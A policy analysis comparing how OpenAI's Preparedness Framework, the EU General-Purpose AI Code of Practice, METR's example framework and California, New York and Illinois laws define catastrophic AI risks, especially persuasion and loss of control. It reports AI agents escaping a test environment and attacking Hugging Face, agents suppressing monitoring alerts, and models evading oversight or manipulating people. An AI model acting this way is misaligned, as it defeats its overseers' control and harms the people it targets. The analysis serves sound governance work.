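Whether the harm is net new depends on how one describes it. Propaganda and election interference are old, but the criterion also covers scale and cost, and OpenAI's main concern in 2023 was the falling cost of persuasion. Persuasion at the old critical level would be new under any description.

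The remaining requirement is that the harm be instantaneous or irremediable. Harm from persuasion may not meet it, because people can change their minds again, and a country can respond to propaganda with better information or vote differently at the next election. The fading effects in the GPT-4o voice study fit this view. So does OpenAI's statement that many persuasion risks need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", which implies that solutions exist.

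By OpenAI's reasoning, persuasion fails the severity criterion and probably the last criterion too. It could still have been included in the Research Categories, which are for risks that miss the criteria but could "cause or contribute to severe harm". OpenAI chooses which of these risks to research, but leaving persuasion out suggests that it either no longer believed persuasion could contribute to severe harm or thought other parts of the company could deal with it. Its announcement points to the second explanation.

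### Where OpenAI moved the risk

OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave; through limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying; and through investigations of misuse, including influence operations. In the framework itself, OpenAI said it would also keep studying its models' persuasive abilities and their effects on users' emotional well-being. It also cited its role in C2PA, an industry group that develops standards for recording where digital content came from, and its support for state bills on the same subject in Florida and California.

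These measures address some of the danger. Investigators can see coordinated accounts, repeated posting and other features of real campaigns that OpenAI's tests missed. Provenance records can help people recognise an AI-generated video, though they do much less for someone whom a chatbot persuades in a private conversation. But like usage policies in general, these measures do not commit OpenAI to testing a model before release.

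Version 2 kept part of the old persuasion category within two of its Research Categories. Long-range autonomy includes successful social engineering, meaning the manipulation of people as part of an attack, and undermining safeguards includes deception. Version 2 no longer covers the ability to change what large numbers of people believe.

### The dispute over the removal

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the most detailed objection, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He had considered persuasion one of the best parts of the original framework and objected that it was now not even a Research Category. The only technical explanation he could find was the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He accepted its logic, since a harm is less urgent if people can deal with it after it starts.

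Mowshowitz objected that a strongly persuasive model can prevent the remedy from working. If it persuades enough people, they will not want to reverse what it has done, and they may persuade others to leave it alone. A model at OpenAI's old critical grade for persuasion could presumably also convince its testers that it was not critical. Mowshowitz thought this problem would begin well below the critical grade, and he did not believe society could respond effectively even to a model graded high.

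The argument is speculative, because nobody had shown a model with anything like that ability, but OpenAI's other categories are speculative in the same way. OpenAI tracks self-improvement, whose Critical threshold describes a superhuman scientist, because it wants safeguards ready before such a model exists. By that standard, GPT-4o's mild and temporary effects are weak evidence about whether persuasion belongs in the framework, because they show only that the danger did not yet exist in 2024.

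*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), an article in Fortune, quotes other critics. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated media, called the change a mistake because language models are becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was simply pursuing revenue. Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution said that persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to children, to people who know little about AI, and in authoritarian states. Her point amounts to an objection to the severity criterion, since a model could harm many vulnerable people one at a time without causing the kind of disaster the criterion covers.

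The same article quotes Shyam Krishna, a research leader at RAND Europe, among the critics, but his comments were mostly descriptive. He said OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or add it to its existing rules on model development and use. He added that it remained to be seen how this would work in politics, where the persuasive power of AI is "still a contested issue".

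The best argument for the removal is that OpenAI had no test to show when a model had reached a persuasion threshold, and a threshold protects people only if such a test exists. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn anonymously that persuasion was difficult to evaluate before release and that terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with it. If most of the danger lies in how someone distributes and repeats a message, monitoring real use could also catch more of it than laboratory tests would.

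The same researcher called persuasion more ambivalent than weapons or cyberattacks. Researchers at Cornell and MIT, for instance, found that conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories. Biology and cybersecurity have beneficial uses too, but a developer can refuse requests about particular pathogens or targets. Whether persuasion helps or harms often depends on whether the message is true and what the sender intends, and a persuasiveness score measures neither.

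*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a largely sceptical review of version 2 on the forum LessWrong, nevertheless endorses the removal of persuasion in a footnote. Its author was somewhat worried about manipulation and deception, but less worried about the ability to change people's views, which had been OpenAI's focus.

These arguments are good reasons to drop the thresholds. They are less convincing as reasons to leave persuasion out of the Research Categories, where OpenAI could have kept working on better tests without basing release decisions on unreliable ones. OpenAI included nuclear weapons in those categories, although they are also hard to test for.

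### The European drafts

When OpenAI made this change, drafts of the EU Code of Practice already listed manipulation among the risks, but it was less clear how much testing the final text would require. Goldman and Kahn reported that some Members of the European Parliament were unhappy with the latest draft because they thought it made testing for disinformation and harm to democracy voluntary. Three months later, the final Code required signatories to assess harmful manipulation.

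OpenAI could still restore the persuasion category under Version 2, which lists "relevant legal and policy mandates" among the factors OpenAI considers when choosing which risks to cover. OpenAI later responded to the Code in its separate compliance framework instead.

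## The four risks in the EU Code of Practice, from July 2025

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. On July 10, the European Commission published the final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Its signatories, including OpenAI, agree to assess the risk of manipulation before they put an advanced model on the market.

Only one of the Code's three chapters, on safety and security, deals with systemic risks. It applies to the most advanced models; CSET's examples are GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Article 55 of the AI Act requires the companies behind such models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" but does not name any. The chapter names four and sets out a procedure for finding others.

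### Two routes into the assessment

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* sets out two ways for a risk to be included in a company's assessment. Four "specified" risks are included automatically: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. A signatory must assess them for every model in scope, even if it considers one far-fetched. It can use methods simpler than the state of the art only if they conclusively rule the risk out.

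Every other risk enters through an open search, in which the signatory:

1. lists the risks its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole;
2. analyses the nature of those risks and where they come from;
3. decides which of them are systemic.

The signatory must draw on examples in the chapter's appendix for its list. These include major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, concentration of power, child sexual abuse material, and harm to public mental health or democratic processes. It must also take account of past incidents and relevant information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

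A systemic risk has three essential characteristics, all from the Act. It is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact can spread at scale through the companies and people who use the model. Six other characteristics, including how quickly the harm can happen and how hard it is to reverse, help determine whether a risk is systemic.

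OpenAI applies a stricter test here than the Code does, tracking a harm only if it is immediate or irremediable. Persuasion probably failed that test. Under the Code, speed and irreversibility count towards treating a risk as systemic, but a slow, reversible harm can still qualify.

The signatory must also consider a long list of possible sources of risk. These include fourteen capabilities, such as long-term planning, evading human oversight and automating AI research, and ten tendencies, such as power-seeking, discriminatory bias and "colluding" with other AI models. Automated AI R&D is not one of the four specified risks, but a signatory must still consider it because it may cause one of them.

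The open search leaves a lot to the company's judgement. A signatory has to assess manipulation, but it could look into discrimination, decide that its model poses no systemic risk of it, and stop there, as long as it describes to the AI Office how it reached that conclusion.

### The four definitions

Appendix 1.4 of the chapter defines the specified risks as follows:

- CBRN is the risk of enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents. A model might make it much easier for malicious actors to develop, acquire or use the weapons or materials, or it might make the consequences much worse.
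- Loss of control is the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It may emerge from misalignment, deception, self-replication, power-seeking or resistance to changes in the model's goals, or from a model creating or improving AI systems on its own.
- Cyber offence is the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. Examples of how a model could do this are finding vulnerabilities automatically, writing the code that exploits them, and scaling up attacks.
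- Harmful manipulation is the risk that a model enables "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", where the targets are either large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. The means are persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, and the definition stresses conversations of many turns and influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

None of the Code's definitions of the four risks includes a casualty figure. The casualty figure in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework made it easy to argue that persuasion didn't belong there. A signatory can't use the same argument under the Code, because its definition of manipulation includes undermining democratic processes as a harm.

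The definition of loss of control also does not require anyone to misuse the model. Meta's 2025 method began with what "threat actors" might do, so it would have missed most of what the definition covers.

The Code defines harmful manipulation narrowly. A romance scam against one pensioner is outside the definition unless it is part of something much larger, because the manipulation must target a large population or high-stakes decision-makers. A chatbot that makes lonely users dependent on it is harder to classify. It could harm a large population, but the harm may not involve a "strategic" distortion. A signatory would more naturally consider this under public mental health, in the open search, where it decides for itself whether the risk is systemic.

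### What a signatory must do about each risk

For each risk it identifies, a signatory writes scenarios of how the harm could occur and then gathers evidence. Some of the evidence is independent of the model, such as research papers, incident databases and forecasts. The rest comes from testing the model with at least state-of-the-art methods, including open-ended tests meant to find unexpected behaviour. The signatory then estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, and a qualitative estimate such as "moderate" is enough.

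The signatory must then decide whether the risk is acceptable, using tiers, the Code's equivalent of capability thresholds. It must define these tiers by measurable model capabilities, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. Once a model reaches the top tier, the signatory therefore has to update its framework with a higher one.

Measure 4.1 lets a signatory use some other criterion if tiers are "not suitable" for a risk, but this exception doesn't cover the four risks, which include manipulation. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Under this rule, that argument could justify a framework without tiers for discrimination or privacy, but not for manipulation.

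A signatory's framework must describe the safeguards for each tier and estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The company must also leave a safety margin, because its tests may have understated the model's abilities and its safeguards may fail. It may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. If not, it has to add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model, and assess it again. But each company decides how much risk is acceptable, so one with a high tolerance could follow every step and still release a model that others would withhold.

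The company reports all this to the AI Office in a Model Report, normally by the day the model goes on the market. The report must contain:

- a detailed justification for treating the risks as acceptable, and the conditions under which it would no longer hold;
- the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each;
- the safeguards in place and their limitations;
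- any available reports from outside evaluators.

A signatory must update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed. The company must also report serious incidents by set deadlines. It has five days to make an initial report if its model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights out of secure storage.

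The AI Office receives the unredacted framework, but a signatory has to publish only a summary, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. It can also remove sensitive details from the summary. A company may therefore have covered a domain in the version it sent to the AI Office even if the domain is missing from its published framework, and outsiders who compare published frameworks can't detect this.

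### What a framework with all four risks looks like

METR has written a sample document for developers to adapt. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) comes from the perspective of a hypothetical developer and follows the Code closely. These are the tiers in the version of November 18, 2025, with some of the safeguards that go with them:

| Risk | What puts a model in the tier | Some of the safeguards |
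|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence, tier 1 | It solves, half the time, attack challenges that take a median human expert eight hours | Identity checks on customers who want advanced cyber abilities, monitoring, bans |
| Cyber offence, tier 2 | It does the same with challenges that take 40 hours | Access for highly vetted users only, advance notice to government cybersecurity agencies |
| CBRN | It gives non-experts interactive, expert-level help that makes them significantly more likely to succeed with a chemical or biological weapon that could kill over 100 people | Refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, thousands of hours of attempts to break the safeguards |
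| Loss of control, AI R&D | It completes, half the time, machine learning projects that take experts at least 40 hours, or more than doubles the speed of researchers' work | A case that the model will not sabotage the company, with approval from an outside organisation |
| Loss of control, sabotage | It could sabotage safety-critical work inside the company, for example by planting hidden goals in the next model | Automated monitoring of its reasoning, limited permissions, human oversight of high-stakes decisions |
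| Harmful manipulation | Blank | No training to influence users covertly, monitoring for propaganda, a usage policy |

METR says it does not believe that this example framework is state of the art or that it reduces risks to acceptable levels. The example is still useful because it shows how specific a tier can be and where even specialists had trouble writing one.

In METR's August 2025 version of the tiers, a model reached the AI R&D tier with eight-hour projects, and cyber offence had only one tier. Three months later, the AI R&D figure was 40 hours and cyber offence had a second tier. METR presumably set higher tiers because models were improving and the Code requires a tier that models have not reached.

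For manipulation, METR copied the Code's definition, noted that developers should define a measurable tier, and left the tier itself blank in both versions. It suggested two published studies as possible tests, one of how persuasive language models are and one of AI-generated propaganda. It also warned that benchmark scores generally don't translate clearly into capacity for real-world harm. METR specialises in the autonomy of AI systems, so its failure to fill in the tier is not strong evidence that nobody could. But METR has no product to sell, which makes it less likely that developers leave out this tier only for commercial reasons.

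Persuasion does appear elsewhere in the November version, which lists superhuman ability in a narrow field "like cybersecurity or persuasion" as one sign that a model has reached the sabotage tier. METR therefore treated extreme persuasive ability as a warning about loss of control, but gave no way to measure that ability.

The CBRN tier covers only chemical and biological weapons. METR leaves out nuclear weapons because the materials are so hard to get, which is close to OpenAI's reasoning. It leaves out radiological weapons because it expects them to kill relatively few people even if an attack succeeds, an argument that OpenAI did not make.

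Whether a tier covering only chemical and biological weapons satisfies the Code is debatable. The Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached for each risk, and it counts CBRN as a single risk, so such a tier may meet the wording of Measure 4.1. But the signatory must also justify how its tiers keep the whole CBRN risk acceptable, including the radiological and nuclear parts. A developer that omits these weapons without explanation has not justified this. Including METR's reasons in its framework would be a start.

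### From five risks to four

Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code as chairs and vice-chairs of working groups, and they revised it in response to several rounds of comments. Participants had until November 28, 2024, to respond to the first draft, according to the *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024). The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second.

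The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which was open for comment until January 15, 2025, listed five compulsory risks. Four correspond to the final list, and the fifth was "large-scale, illegal discrimination", for example when many employers or public bodies use a biased model to make high-stakes decisions about people.

The third draft of the Code probably no longer included discrimination on its compulsory list. The Commission published that draft on March 11, 2025, according to CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). An early edition of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, based on the third draft, already has the final four risks. The published Code mentions discrimination only as an example for the open-ended search for other risks, and lists discriminatory bias as a source of risk.

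The second draft suggests a possible reason. The experts had chosen risks partly by asking whether a model's developer can meaningfully assess them. Whether a biased model causes illegal discrimination depends heavily on who uses it and for what, which the developer often doesn't know. But a developer can measure bias in its own model, so this argument isn't conclusive.

The definitions of the remaining four risks also changed. In the second draft, manipulation had to be large-scale and threaten fundamental rights or democratic values, with election interference as the main example. The final text also covers targeting a few high-stakes decision-makers, so a model that deceives one minister could count. "Loss of human oversight" became "loss of control". The new definition no longer names automated AI research, but it still covers models that create or improve other AI systems. The CBRN definition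 expanded to include accidents as well as attacks.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, objected to the choice of risks in both the first and third drafts. Commenting on the third draft in *EU AI Act*, it welcomed the plan for regular updates because companies could then focus on more immediate concerns instead of trying to predict the technology years ahead. This suggests it considered some of the compulsory risks too speculative.

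Some Members of the European Parliament wanted testing for disinformation and harm to democracy to be compulsory. The final Code partly does this. It puts deliberate manipulation of large populations on the compulsory list, but includes false content and broader damage to democratic processes only as examples for the open search for other risks.

The AI Office also asked whether the list should be in the Code. In a note in the second draft, it pointed out that "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for every provider, including those that don't sign the Code, so the list might fit better in official guidelines. The list stayed in the Code, so only companies that sign the Code are required to assess the four risks by name.

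### Who signed

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reported about 26 initial signatories on August 1, 2025. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies, plus xAI. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed the whole Code.

xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, a decision it announced on July 31, 2025, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). For copyright and transparency it must show by other means that it complies with the Act. On systemic risks xAI has the same commitments as the other five, including manipulation, which its draft framework of February 2025 had not covered.

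Meta refused to sign and was still not on the list of signatories in September 2026. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

### What an omitted domain means in law

A signatory that leaves out one of the four risks breaks its commitments under Measures 2.1 and 4.1. A company can decline a whole chapter, as xAI did with two, but the Code has no procedure for declining a single risk.

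Breaking the Code does not automatically breach the AI Act. Samwald and colleagues wrote that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and since signing is voluntary, departing from it can hardly be conclusive evidence of a breach. A signatory without a manipulation tier could still argue that it had assessed and mitigated the risk well enough for Article 55. But its argument would be weak. The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) says the Commission will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code, so a missing tier would be among the things it looks for.

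The Commission was lenient at first. It said in the FAQ that it would not necessarily treat a company as having broken its commitments if the company failed to implement all of them immediately after signing, and that it would help such companies comply. That allowance was reasonable in August 2025, three weeks after the Code came out, but it becomes a weaker excuse with time. The signatories have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently, and it has discussed manipulation among other subjects.

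A signatory can withdraw at any time, which would put it in the same position as Meta. Article 55 would still apply in full, and the company would have to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they ensure compliance. The Commission suggests doing this with a "gap analysis" that compares the company's measures with the Code's.

In practice, the Commission uses the Code to assess even companies that rejected it. Meta's framework had no loss-of-control domain until April 2026, eight months after Article 55 began to apply. A gap analysis from that period would have had to include an explanation for the omission, whether or not Meta considered the Code legitimate.

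A company outside the Code has more room to defend an omission, because the Commission cannot rely on the list of four risks and would have to argue from the Act's definition of systemic risk. For manipulation, the company might reply that much smaller models can also write effective propaganda, so the risk is not specific to the most advanced ones. The Commission could answer that long, personalised conversations differ from mass-produced articles. Either side could be right. A signatory avoids the dispute because the Code already classes the risk as systemic.

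The Commission warns that companies that have not signed the Code may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about how they comply.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act allow it to demand documents and information from a provider. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce that risk. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

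Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently. Grounds include infringing the Act, giving the Commission incomplete or misleading information, refusing it access to a model, and ignoring a measure it has required.

This list does not include leaving a domain out of a framework or breaking the Code. To fine a company over a missing manipulation tier, the Commission would have to show that the company had failed to assess or mitigate a systemic risk under Article 55. The provision on information may be easier to use. A developer that has never tested for manipulation can't give a complete answer about its results, and if it implies otherwise, it risks a fine for misleading the Commission, regardless of how dangerous its model is.

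Bertuzzi reported that signatories of the Code could expect smaller fines. Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under a code of practice into account when it sets a fine, but the Act does not specify how large the reduction should be, or whether a commitment still counts if the signatory has not kept it.

The list of four risks may also change. The AI Office has promised to review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by summer 2027. Signatories would have to decide whether to sign any new version, so a company that objected to a fifth compulsory risk could decline to sign.

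## The catastrophic risks in California, New York and Illinois law, from September 2025

Under California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, a risk is "catastrophic" only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The EU Code defines its four risks without any casualty figure. SB 53 also limits the definition to incidents in which the AI model does one of several listed things, and manipulating the public is not one of them.

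The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that SB 53 is milder than SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Newsom vetoed. When Newsom signed SB 53, he called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The enacted text, which AGORA reproduces, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to harm above the floor. The risk can come from developing, storing, using or deploying the model, so the definition includes models that the public never sees. In the incident that causes the harm, the model must do at least one of these things:

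- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Theft includes "theft by false pretense", a form of fraud. Property can be intangible, but a fall in the value of shares doesn't count. If a model crashed a company's share price with false news, investors' losses from the fall would therefore not count toward the $1 billion test.

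The harm must also come from a single incident, and SB 53 does not specify where one incident ends and another begins. If an agent stole $10 million from each of 200 banks over a year, its developer could argue that the thefts were 200 incidents, each far below the damage threshold. California could reply that they were a single incident because one agent carried them all out under one plan.

The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that a model causes together with other software if the model did not materially contribute. It also excludes risks from information that anyone can find in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a broad, general-purpose AI model), so a developer can cite a textbook but not a rival's chatbot. Anthropic's original policy used a similar baseline, while Meta's uplift studies did not.

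### How the list compares with the frameworks

The frameworks match the laws most closely on help with CBRN weapons, although Meta left out nuclear and radiological weapons and OpenAI later dropped its thresholds for them.

The property figure makes radiological weapons particularly hard to leave out. METR omitted them because they would kill relatively few people, but under SB 53, a radiological device that killed nobody could still count if the contamination ruined more than $1 billion worth of property, which seems possible in the centre of a large city. A developer using METR's reasoning in California would also need to address property damage.

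SB 53 also covers smaller attacks than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does. A chemical attack that killed 200 people would be catastrophic under the law but below the framework's threshold.

For cyberattacks, the frameworks usually cover more than the law does. Their thresholds describe what a model can do, whether or not a person is directing it, while SB 53 covers a cyberattack only if it happens without meaningful human supervision.

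The other crimes have few counterparts in the frameworks. In March 2025, none of the seven developers had a risk domain for murder, assault or extortion by an unsupervised model. The closest matches were Meta's outcome on automated scams, which was written for scams with a person behind them, and the con-artist test in OpenAI's former persuasion category.

A developer could answer that a model able to commit these crimes alone would reach some other threshold first. That is fair for an agent that steals $1 billion by breaking into a bank's computers, which a cyber threshold should cover. It is less convincing for an agent that talks a company's finance staff into transferring the money, because that agent needs to be good at deception but doesn't need to write an exploit, copy itself or do AI research. Losses above $1 billion from a single fraud would be extraordinary, though, which may be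 one reason developers haven't written a threshold for it.

SB 53 classifies a model's conduct by the crime it would be if a human had done it, so a court need not decide whether a model can commit a crime. But murder and theft depend partly on intent, and the statute does not specify how a court should decide what a model intended.

The last item, evading control, is nine words long in the statute, which does not explain what "control" means. The Code's definition is fuller and sets no minimum harm. SB 53's minimum excludes less than it appears to, because it applies to harm that a developer could foresee, even if that harm has not happened yet. A model that copied itself to an outside server and then sat idle could therefore still pose a catastrophic risk.

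SB 53 also covers loss of control in its requirements on internal use. Each framework must describe how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using models inside the company, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". A developer therefore has to write about loss of control even if it considers the risk far-fetched. The law specifies no comparable topic for biological weapons or cyberattacks.

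Manipulation has no such route into the definition, which covers it only as a means to something else on the list, such as fraud by an unsupervised agent. A model that swung a national election by deceiving millions of voters would have done none of the listed things, and the immediate damage would be neither deaths nor lost property.

### New York and Illinois

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk as "virtually identical" to those of California and New York. A risk domain missing from a developer's framework under one of the three laws is therefore missing under all of them. The laws differ in what a developer must do and who checks compliance.

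| | California, SB 53 | New York, amended RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish a framework starts | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Protection for whistleblowers in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agency that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |

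The New York details come from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and, on whistleblowers, from MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The Illinois reporting deadline comes from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

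New York's regulator may matter more than the wording of its statute. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the amended act gives the Department of Financial Services broad power to make and enforce rules. The department could perhaps use these rules to specify how much detail a framework must contain. New York must also agree to a developer's schedule for reporting on risks from internal use, while California lets developers choose their own reasonable schedule.

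The Illinois audit may not catch missing domains. The Senate's text does not require the auditor to judge whether the developer picked the right risks or set sensible thresholds, so a weak framework could pass. The auditor reports on the company's internal controls and on whether the company has substantially complied with the act's section on frameworks. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and must receive unredacted documents. The company then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

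### Two attacks on hospitals

Two hypothetical attacks show how much the human-supervision condition matters. In the first, a criminal uses a frontier model to attack a group of hospital networks, picking the targets, reading what the model finds and approving each step. The attack destroys $1.2 billion worth of data and equipment, and nobody dies. In the second, an agent running on the same model does the same damage with no person supervising it.

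| | A person directs the model | An agent acts unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably not a catastrophic risk | A catastrophic risk |
| The Code | Cyber offence | Cyber offence, and loss of control if people cannot reliably direct or stop the agent |
| A typical cyber threshold, such as OpenAI's "High" | Depends on what the model can do | The same test, though full automation is stronger evidence |

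These answers are an interpretation of the texts, not a court's ruling. The doubtful one is whether SB 53 covers the directed attack. The damage exceeds $1 billion, but the attack does not fit the item on cyberattacks because the criminal supervises the model throughout. It also does not fit the item on evading control very well, because the model does what its user wants. California could argue that a model is outside its developer's control once a user has bypassed its safeguards. But in that case the criminal has evaded the developer's control, and the item covers only evasion by the model.

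Two provisions of SB 53 support a broader reading. The opening findings describe catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", with AI-enabled hacking among the examples. The act also requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. A court could use these provisions to decide a borderline case, such as one where a criminal types one instruction and comes back two days later, which would be hard to call meaningful supervision. But if the criminal approves every step, a court would have to ignore most of the condition to bring the attack within the definition.

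The Code has no equivalent condition, so its definition of cyber offence should cover both versions if the attack is sophisticated enough.

A typical cyber threshold applies to models, usually before release, rather than to attacks. A model that could attack the hospitals on its own would very likely reach OpenAI's High threshold. If the model only helped the criminal, whether it reached a threshold would depend on how much of the work it did. Meta's first cyber outcome requires full automation, so a model that needs guidance at each step would not meet it.

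On this reading, a framework that dealt only with unsupervised attacks would therefore cover everything in SB 53's item on cyberattacks. None of the seven developers has defined its cyber domain that narrowly. Before the law existed, most had already committed to testing whether their models could help human attackers.

### Developers must follow what they wrote

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes its approach to ten topics, including the capability thresholds it uses, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators and its plans for serious incidents. The law sets no capability thresholds of its own. The developer chooses the framework's content, and the state can then penalise the developer for not following it.

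California's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a large developer:

- fails to publish or submit a compliant document;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or about how it manages that risk or follows its framework;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- fails to comply with its own framework.

Nobody else can sue for these penalties. A company that made a false statement has a defence if it acted in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time. New York has the same four grounds for penalties, with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois also treats repeat violations separately, according to Latham & Watkins.

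A single $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, roughly the smallest that the "large developer" rules cover. Under the EU AI Act, the same company could face a fine about fifteen times as large. California could multiply the penalty by finding many violations, but SB 53 does not specify whether each model, day or broken promise counts as a separate violation.

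Under SB 53, a developer can change its framework at any time, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. When OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats out of its binding categories in April 2025, it gave its reasons voluntarily. A developer that made the same change under SB 53 would probably have to justify it, but one that stopped covering manipulation might not, because manipulation is outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

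SB 53 does not clearly say which of a company's documents is legally its framework. The act defines a framework as protocols for managing catastrophic risks. A developer could publish one document for the state, make broader promises in a separate voluntary policy, and then argue that breaking those promises doesn't violate its framework. Anthropic published a separate compliance document in December 2025. A voluntary policy is still subject to the act's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which applies wherever the company makes them.

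### An accusation and a lawsuit

In February 2026, less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group made the first public accusation under the law. It alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, and therefore the law, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that the case could become the first test of SB 53 and expose OpenAI to millions of dollars in fines. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". Only the Attorney General could take the allegation to court.

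Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over a different matter. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes a formal investigation into the attack and wider monitoring of whether AI companies comply with California law.

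The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state accuses OpenAI of "unfair" or "fraudulent" practices. In the complaint, Bonta alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, that OpenAI had missed or ignored earlier signs of their escape, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. He also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

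OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out one company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

The state probably had practical reasons to rely on older laws. Under SB 53, the Attorney General can seek only a civil penalty, while in this suit the state asks a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits. Relying on the older laws also avoids a dispute over SB 53's definitions. The agents' conduct resembles two items on the list, an unsupervised cyberattack and evading the developer's control. But in the introduction to the complaint, Bonta alleges no deaths and puts no figure on the damage. To call the conduct a catastrophic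 risk, he would have to show that OpenAI could have foreseen an incident on a far larger scale.

It is just as uncertain whether OpenAI had to report the attack under SB 53. Most kinds of "critical safety incident" involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The exception is a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Even that doesn't count if it happens during an evaluation designed to provoke the behaviour. OpenAI could argue that its agents were in a test, and California could argue that the company had not designed the test to make them escape. In the lawsuit, Bonta also cites OpenAI's report that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This might fit the definition better, because it seems to have happened outside a test.

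### The argument that the law rewards narrow drafting

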